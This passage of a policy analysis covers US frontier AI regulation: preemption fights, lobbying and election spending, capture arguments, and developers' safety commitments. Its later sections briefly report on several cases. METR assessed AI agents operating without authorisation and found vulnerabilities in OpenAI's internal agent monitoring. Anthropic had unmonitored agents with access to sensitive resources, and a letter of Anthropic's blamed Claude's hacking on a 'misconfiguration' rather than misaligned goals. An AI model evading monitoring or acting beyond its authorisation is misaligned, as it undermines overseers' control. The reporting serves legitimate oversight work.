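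In March 2025, Google told the White House that it supported preemption of state laws on frontier models. It argued that regulating these models was a federal responsibility and that the national framework should focus on national security. OpenAI now similarly says that states shouldn't manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. Federal officials have classified information and specialists that no state can match. But no federal law yet requires them to do those reviews, so a state that leaves the job to them is relying on voluntary agreements and the administration's ad hoc measures.

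Microsoft's and Meta's positions on preemption are less clear. The best evidence is the Financial Times report on the moratorium, which describes their lobbyists' position rather than a published policy. Platformer's list of the requests in Zuckerberg's August essay doesn't include preemption, but his objection to any delay of a release would apply equally to state and federal laws.

### Anthropic's draft bill and its own condition

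Hashim reports that Anthropic's October draft bill would preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, so the framework's condition is a fair test of the draft.

| Condition in the June framework | What the October draft would do |
|---|---|
| Federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Allow a block only for an imminent risk; let evaluators certify themselves; stop Commerce from setting standards for them |
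| Preemption only where Congress has taken over a function | Preempt state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone |
| State laws and common-law claims survive outside those functions | Stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
| Unclear wording favours the states | Use preemption wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough" |

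The draft clearly fails the first condition. Besides narrowing the power to block, it drops the standards and possible licences for evaluators that the framework had suggested. The draft does reasonably well on the second condition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft preempts state law on only a few subjects, all close to those the framework names.

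The limit on state courts is the most serious conflict with the framework. An injured person might still be able to sue for damages, but a state judge could not take the model down to prevent the injury. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for letting only the federal government block models, since one state's order could in practice remove a model from the whole country. That argument would be stronger if the draft made the federal power easier to use.

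The draft would still add some safeguards that today's state laws lack. SB 53 requires no outside evaluation and gives California no power to block a release. The main drawback would come later, when a state wanted to respond to a new danger and could not. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules, because the draft doesn't let Commerce do it. The FRONTIER Act would preempt much the same state laws but lets Commerce raise some of its requirements, which makes the loss of state authority easier to accept. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the preemption clause.

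### The executive order against state laws

After the moratorium failed, Republicans in Congress tried in November 2025 to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*. That failed too, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law, so the order works through lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

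- The Attorney General sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to some leftover federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission explains when federal law against deception preempts state laws that require a model to alter truthful answers.

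The order's main example is a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, but the order could also apply to frontier safety laws. It requires the Commerce Department to list state laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly disclosure laws. The order exempts child-safety laws only from the bill that White House advisers were to draft for Congress, so the task force could still sue over child-safety laws.

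The order also argues that 50 sets of rules are hardest on startups. This is a fair complaint about state AI laws in general, since state legislators had 741 AI bills pending in March 2025. But it is a poor argument against SB 53, because the law's main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and few startups earn that much.

Federal agencies were slow to carry out the order. Only the Justice Department met its deadline, creating the task force on 9 January, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The FCC's deadline depends on when Commerce publishes its list, so a late list also delays the disclosure standard. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the FCC's involvement, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With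 Substantive Discussion Draft*. California continued to pass AI laws, and on 30 September 2026 Newsom signed more bills, including new protections for workers, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

### Where Congress stands

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that again asked for preemption. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains that the framework did not change the law. The first detailed bipartisan text came from Obernolte and Trahan on 4 June, seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, their draft would have preempted state laws on developing AI models, but apparently not laws on using them, and the preemption would have ended after three years.

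An expiry date is a sensible protection. If the federal system turned out to be weak, states would get their powers back without a vote in Congress, and developers would have a reason to help make the federal rules work. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Six days after the draft appeared, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

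By September the Senate Commerce Committee was holding its own bipartisan talks. OpenAI was their strongest supporter, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical, saying that the talks could end in the industry policing itself. OpenAI's support fits Lehane's advice that week not to let the perfect become the enemy of the good. Accepting a weak law makes sense if it can be improved later, but one that preempts the states removes one of the main ways to improve it. Anthropic's scepticism was consistent with its June condition, though its own draft a month later had a similar weakness.

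The talks had not produced a law by 8 December, when Microsoft asked Congress to pass one in the first half of 2027. The FRONTIER Act was still listed as pending in a House committee. California, New York and Illinois have enacted their laws, though New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

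## Lobbying, campaign money and regulatory capture

While Congress considers these bills, the developers are spending record sums to influence it. Some of their executives and investors also tried to influence who would be elected to Congress in the 2026 midterms.

### How a request reaches lawmakers

Published papers are the most visible channel. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI offered midterm candidates of both parties proposals that included free access to basic AI tools and a national tracker of productivity gains (Jones, 2026, *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*). Most other channels are harder to follow, because American law more often requires companies to disclose how much they spend than what they ask for.

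| Channel | Example | What the law makes public |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | OpenAI's proposals for candidates | Nothing beyond the paper itself |
| Private drafts | Anthropic's October bill | Nothing about the text |
| Registered lobbying | All five large developers | Every quarter: total spending, the lobbyists' names, the topics and bills, and which chambers or agencies they contacted |
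| Trade groups | Chamber of Progress | The group's own lobbying, but usually not what each member pays |
| Research funding | Anthropic's $200 million for economic research | No general duty for companies |
| Super PACs | Leading the Future | Donors and spending |
| Political nonprofits, known as 501(c)(4)s | Public First Action | Spending on election advertising, but usually not donors |
| Company PACs | Anthropic's AnthroPAC | Larger donors, and gifts to candidates |

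Companies don't have to state their position on a bill in a lobbying report, so a filing that lists the FRONTIER Act could come from a company that wants to pass it, weaken it or defeat it. The public saw Anthropic's draft only because Politico obtained a copy, and the company then "found itself on the defensive" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

A super PAC can take unlimited money from companies and individuals but can't give it to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. A company PAC can give to candidates, but only from its employees' voluntary contributions. Anthropic formed a company PAC in April 2026, with contributions capped at the legal limit of $5,000 per person per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A donor who wants to stay anonymous can give to a political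 nonprofit, which can then pass money to a super PAC in the nonprofit's own name.

### What the developers spend on lobbying

Meta spends far more on federal lobbying than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its $26.3 million in 2025 was the most of any company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. But OpenAI and Anthropic are catching up. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft stayed about level.

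| Developer | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | About $13.1 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | About $3 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $2.2 million |

xAI is missing because it belongs to SpaceX, which lobbies on much else. X, the social network linked to it, spent only $190,000 in the first quarter, according to the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group.

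These totals cover all of each company's lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that in the first quarter Meta and Google also lobbied on children's online safety, and Microsoft on tax and software patents. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's second-quarter topics included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, which are closer to its published agenda. The gap between Meta and Anthropic on AI policy alone is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the table.

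Spending rose again in the third quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of the large technology companies. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) add up to $4.4 million. The two counts evidently include different things, so combining them into one trend would be a mistake.

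Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

### Whose money is behind the election networks

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI election spending in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Reporters often describe them as OpenAI's side and Anthropic's side. That description is roughly right about the people involved but misleading about the companies' money.

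Leading the Future's committees raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on election filings. About 93% came from three sources. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The tracker lists the Brockmans' gift as coming from an "AI company", although it was their own money.

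In April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is at least $59 million more than its committees' filings show. Some of the difference may have been pledges, and some may have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

In a February memo, Lehane told OpenAI staff that the company was not giving to PACs or political nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). Employees pressed him about Leading the Future in May, and in June OpenAI said in a published statement that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It added that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that the company neither directs Leading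 the Future nor has visibility into its operations.

Some evidence supports the distinction. That same month, OpenAI endorsed New York's RAISE Act in its policy agenda while Leading the Future was spending millions against one of the act's authors. But a state legislator who sees OpenAI's president funding that campaign has little reason to be reassured by the endorsement. OpenAI also benefits if the network deters stricter bills, whether or not the company wants that outcome.

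Anthropic donated $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs. Anthropic (2026) says neither donation can be used to influence any federal, state or local election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that many people had assumed the first donation would pay for campaign advertisements. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026)).

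Even with the restriction, the gift could increase election spending, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and planned to spend half on public education and half on elections. A restricted $10 million gift can cover the education, which lets the nonprofit spend the full $20 million on elections. Public First Action had enough money from other donors to do this. It said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)), and Anthropic had given a quarter of that by then.

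| Recipient | Company money | Money from executives and investors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | None from OpenAI; a small gift from the AI search company Perplexity | $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz; $25 million from the Brockmans |
| Public First network | $40 million from Anthropic, barred from elections | $1 million from Amodei |
| Meta's own super PACs | "Tens of millions" pledged | None needed |

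Meta is the clearest example of a developer putting its own money into elections. According to Issue One, it promised the money to two of its own super PACs that work at state level. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) says AI developers and key individuals gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and political nonprofits. That total indicates the scale of the spending, but it combines company donations with personal ones, which a company's board can't stop.

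### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. The table lists that primary and the contested general elections in which either network had a clear stake.

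| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint lost |
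| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | None listed | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

In these general elections, Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one race out of four and Public First in two out of four. In most of the races, the sums were too small to have had much effect on the outcome.

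Counting safe races can make a campaign-spending network look far more successful. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

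The networks grew cautious after New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres. The South Carolina race fits his explanation. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have lost her votes. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

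Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the effort failed if its aim was to replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. The aim may instead have been to frighten other legislators. Citation Needed's figures support that reading, since practically all the money the network spent against candidates went to opposing Bores. Election results and filings can't show whether it worked, because they don't record a legislator's decision not to sponsor a bill after watching an $8 million campaign.

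Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent money on elections. By late June, groups that favour safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim fits lobbying somewhat better than elections, given Meta's lobbying budget.

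### Public positions and private ones

Because lobbying reports omit positions, outsiders can compare what a company says in public with what it asks for in private only when a document leaks or an official releases one. Four cases involving frontier developers have a reasonable record on both sides:

- **OpenAI and the EU's AI Act.** In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license powerful models. A month later Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent European officials in 2022, which argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves.
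- **Google and state laws.** Google publicly supported preemption for frontier models in March 2025. That summer its lobbyists reportedly pressed senators for a moratorium on state AI laws of nearly every kind.
- **OpenAI and open models.** In July 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in warning officials about powerful open models. Days later OpenAI signed the public letter defending them.
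- **Anthropic and the power to block.** Anthropic's private draft bill set a higher bar for blocking a model than its published framework did.

The private position differed clearly from the public one in three of the four cases, and in the fourth, Google's, it went further in the same direction. These cases overstate how often developers contradict themselves, because documents that match a company's public position are rarely leaked. Some of the differences also have innocent explanations. OpenAI, for example, wrote its European paper before ChatGPT existed and may have changed its mind. But the differences mostly favour the company, which is a good reason to require developers to publish any bill text they give to lawmakers.

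### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Critics often accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of attempting this when they call for regulation. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) thinks the term is too generous to big companies, because they don't need to capture rules they created themselves.

The full argument has four premises:

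1. Safety rules cost large and small developers similar amounts, so they hurt small ones more.
2. The leading developers know this and favour such rules for that reason.
3. Warnings about catastrophe raise the standing of the companies that give them, by making their products seem powerful and their advice essential.
4. Lawmakers depend on those companies for expertise, so the rules end up fitting the companies' interests.

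Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If testing and reports cost every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, 2% for one that earns $500 million, and 20% for one that earns $50 million. But SB 53 and Anthropic's framework exempt most small companies, and a developer that mainly wanted to drive out startups would not have asked for an exemption. The exemption moves the barrier to the point where a challenger becomes large enough to be a serious competitor. It then has to produce the same documents as Anthropic, which already publishes most of them.

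Pielemeier and colleagues link to a post by Cohere, a smaller rival, on who gets to define the rules for AI as an example of pushback from competitors. Cohere reported about $240 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025, less than half of Anthropic's proposed revenue threshold, so the proposed rules would probably not apply to it. Compliance costs therefore can't fully explain its objection. It still matters who defines the rules, because a company that grows past the threshold will have to follow procedures that its larger competitors designed around their own.

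The second premise does not explain well which companies support which rules. Google and Meta can afford compliance more easily than almost any other company, so they should be the strongest supporters of costly rules. But both opposed SB 1047, as did OpenAI, and Meta rejects any review that delays a release. Anthropic fits the premise better, but it has also proposed waiting periods that would bind the leading developers first. A defender of the capture argument can reply that companies oppose the rules that would hurt them and support the rest. That is often true, but if support and opposition both count as evidence of capture, nothing a company does could count as evidence against it.

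Changes to bills are more informative. SB 53 lost a requirement for annual outside audits before it passed, the final RAISE Act had lower fines, and Anthropic's draft would have stopped the Commerce Department from setting safety standards. All three changes made the rules easier on large developers. They are evidence of capture in the sense of weak regulation, which is not the kind that critics of Anthropic usually have in mind.

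Warnings bring developers some prestige, because "too dangerous to release" is a flattering description of a product and officials want to meet the people who built it. But the warnings have also brought Anthropic accusations of spreading a hoax and given voters and politicians a reason to restrict its business. People who gain nothing from a developer's success give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. A company's motive for a warning is a reason to check the warning against the evidence.

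The premise about expertise is the strongest. Amodei has said that congressional offices asked Anthropic for legislative language. CAISI depends on developers for access to unreleased models. A company can influence a law by providing this kind of help, without spending much or deceiving anyone.

### What researchers have found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) is the best-known study of capture in AI policy, though it predates the election networks. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry gains influence. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture (such as influence through research funding) in 10, and information management in 9. Media capture and cultural capture through status each came up in 7. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation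 that favoured some goals over others.

This supports the fourth premise of the capture argument more than the second. Because the study relies on seventeen interviews, it can show which channels informed people worry about but not how often those channels change a law.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act. It reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The finding is relevant to Google's proposal for an industry-funded standards body, though membership alone doesn't prove that anyone skewed a standard in industry's favor.

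*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) combines spending data with Newsweek's scores for every member of Congress, which run from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. The pattern suggests much of the money goes to politicians who already agree with the donors. It can't show whether the money changes politicians' minds, because the donations weren't randomly assigned.

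Outside AI policy, Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran a randomized experiment with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local campaign donors. The group told only some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others. This is strong evidence that money buys access, but access doesn't guarantee a result. Large technology companies wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate rejected it.

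### When a costly rule is still a good one

Even if the capture argument is right about the developers' motives, the rules they support could still be worth having. In 1906 the large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection, partly because it would reassure foreign buyers and impose the same standards on smaller packers. They also persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for it and to drop a requirement to put dates on cans. The inspections still made meat safer, but the public lost out on the date labels.

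A similar test works for each clause of an AI bill. Independent evaluation would be useful to the public even if Anthropic can afford it more easily than its rivals. A ban on government safety standards is much harder to defend, although Anthropic can argue that the ban guards against political abuse.

Whether a rule that favors incumbents is worthwhile also depends on the size of the risk. If a rule cost five developers $20 million each a year, it would cover that cost by reducing the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Weaker competition would add to the cost, and preventing deaths would add to the benefit. Nobody can estimate the reduction in risk well, but a reader who thinks the risk is serious should accept a fairly large advantage for incumbents in return for a rule that works.

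Lawmakers can also reduce that advantage without weakening the rule. Anthropic's framework suggests an industry fund to pay for outside evaluators. If the fund charged 0.1% of annual revenue, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000, while one with $20 billion would pay $20 million.

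## Developers' own safety commitments compared with their advocacy

A company that lobbies for a rule can usually start following it before it becomes law. A simple test of developers' policy agendas is therefore whether each company already follows the rules it asks government to impose, and whether it has kept to them when doing so reduced sales, caused delays or embarrassed the company.

| Developer | Rule it wants for everyone | Does it follow the rule now? | Has it done so at a cost? |
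|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report at least every six months | Yes | Yes; its August 2026 report disclosed a long gap in its own safeguards |
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Mostly, but it can redact what they publish | Partly; it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Anthropic | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors | No; it has adopted 14 days | Too early to tell |
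| Anthropic | No training or release past a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Not since February 2026, except while it has a lead | Partly; it delayed one training run by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Testing by CAISI before release | Yes, voluntarily | Yes; it limited the release of GPT-5.6 when officials asked |
| OpenAI | Independent assessment | Partly, through pilots narrower than Altman promised | Somewhat; METR published flaws in its internal monitoring |
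| OpenAI | Common limits on capability | It has announced no limit of its own | Untested |
| Google | Audits of whether a developer follows its own framework | Partly; it joined a pilot assessment by METR | Unclear |
| Google | Certification before the release of a much more capable model | It publishes its own test results | Not always; it published one model's results late |
| Meta | Government access to partly trained models | Unclear | Unclear |

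The late results were for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. Finishing a document on time takes little effort, so this lapse is harder to excuse than refusing to pause while competitors continue.

Companies that ask for little pass this test easily. Zuckerberg's August essay proposes almost nothing that would restrain Meta, so there is little for Meta's conduct to contradict. Anthropic fails two rows partly because it asks for more than anyone else. Whether those failures count against Anthropic depends on whether it has a good reason to wait for its rivals.

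### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required safeguards to match a model's capabilities. If a model became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready, the company promised to hold it back and, if necessary, stop training more capable ones, regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do by itself. Alone, Anthropic will mainly publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and have outsiders review some of the reports. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence over them. Attack of the Fanboy, a games site,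 quoted Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

An appendix on competitors retains a weaker commitment. If Anthropic has a lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can or the lead runs out. For example, if it were two months ahead and needed five months to secure a model, it would have to wait two months and could then go ahead with three months of security work unfinished.

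Anthropic's old promise to pause was never absolute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Before February, pausing was the default, and Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why it wasn't doing so. Now a pause requires someone to show that Anthropic has a lead, which Anthropic itself judges.

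Critics' main objection is about trust. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and so made later coordination harder. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's agenda, because Amodei asked competitors in September to agree on limits. A competitor that saw Anthropic drop one of its own limits in February has good reason to insist that any agreement be enforced by law or checked by an inspector.

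The essay's sequel adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. The August risk report also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these revisions may be improvements, since a threshold written in 2023 was bound to be a bad fit for the models of 2026. But a company that can change its own thresholds will be tempted to do so when they start to restrict it.

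Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode, who says this framework is weaker than the scaling policy and puts no binding limits on models used inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under that law, so by publishing a separate one, Anthropic probably kept the state from enforcing the stricter document. Amodei defends both this and the February change as necessary for flexibility. A company facing legal penalties does need flexibility, but the position is awkward for one that asks Congress to make safety frameworks enforceable.

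### Conditional clauses at the other developers

OpenAI's and Google's frameworks already took competitors' actions into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

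Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others follow similar protocols. It doesn't require Google to announce when it relaxes its safeguards.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A Meta model might therefore not reach that level if a rival's model already offered the same help.

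The reasoning behind these clauses is that a safeguard prevents less harm when an attacker can use another model. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 80. A determined attacker will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's extra 19 refusals prevent few attacks. OpenAI could lower its rate to 81 and still comply with the clause.

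The argument fails if the rival raises its rate to 99, because OpenAI's model then becomes the easier one to misuse, and the April 2025 clause sets no deadline for restoring the old filters. The argument also fails for loss of control. A model that escapes from OpenAI's servers is dangerous whatever Google's models do, and a second badly contained model adds to the risk of disaster. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out relaxing safeguards in such a case, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

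Anthropic's February decision was the most visible part of a wider retreat from safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

### Anthropic's voluntary steps in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

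He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair, since six weeks is half the lead if the nearest competitor is three months behind. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% the same day. We can't tell from one day's trading what investors were reacting to, but even if the delay was a sacrifice, shareholders didn't seem to object to it.

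| Step | What outsiders can check | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed from November to January | Embedded evaluators could confirm the start date from the company's records | Whether the run would really have begun in November |
| Pause in the general release of new advanced models | Anyone can see whether a new model goes on sale | Which models Anthropic would otherwise have released |
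| A 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Evaluators could compare the logs with the rule | Whether work labelled as safety research was also capability research |
| Embedded evaluators | METR says when Anthropic has redacted something | The redacted evidence |

During the six weeks, Anthropic could also use the computing power set aside for the postponed run to do reinforcement learning on existing models or run experiments for the next model. Either would make up some of the lost time. A report on how the company used its chips between November and January would be more informative than the delay itself.

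The 14-day wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait Anthropic wants the law to require. The gap is defensible, because a rule that binds everyone puts each company at less of a disadvantage, and Amodei calls his version experimental. But it means Anthropic has no experience yet with the rule it recommends.

Amodei had already defended Anthropic's wider record in October, in a long reply to Calvin. Calvin's list of the company's failings included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei argued that the company's costly choices of the past year far outweigh these failings. He cited strong filters against biological misuse, holding back Mythos, the clash with the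 Defense Department, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He considers the computing deals and research spending ordinary business that predates his call for a slowdown, and agrees that the company could have handled the letter better.

Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, while Calvin's shows that it keeps building more capable models as fast as it can afford to. Refusing Chinese customers does nothing to slow that development.

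### Equivalents at other developers

No other developer has announced a comparable delay of a training run for safety reasons. The nearest equivalents involve giving outsiders access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the chance that AI agents inside a developer could start operating without authorisation. Google's and Meta's agendas say little about embedded evaluators, so by taking part both companies went further than anything they ask the law to require.

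OpenAI also let METR attack the system that monitors its internal AI agents. METR found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI made a small but real sacrifice by letting a critic publish these findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August risk report covers February to July 2026 and runs to 186 pages. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is picks out two changes for the worse. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes other lapses, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had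 access to sensitive resources. No American law yet requires a company to publish such a detailed list, and a company that cared only about its image would have left much of it out.

In October, METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access that embedded evaluators later received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

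The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

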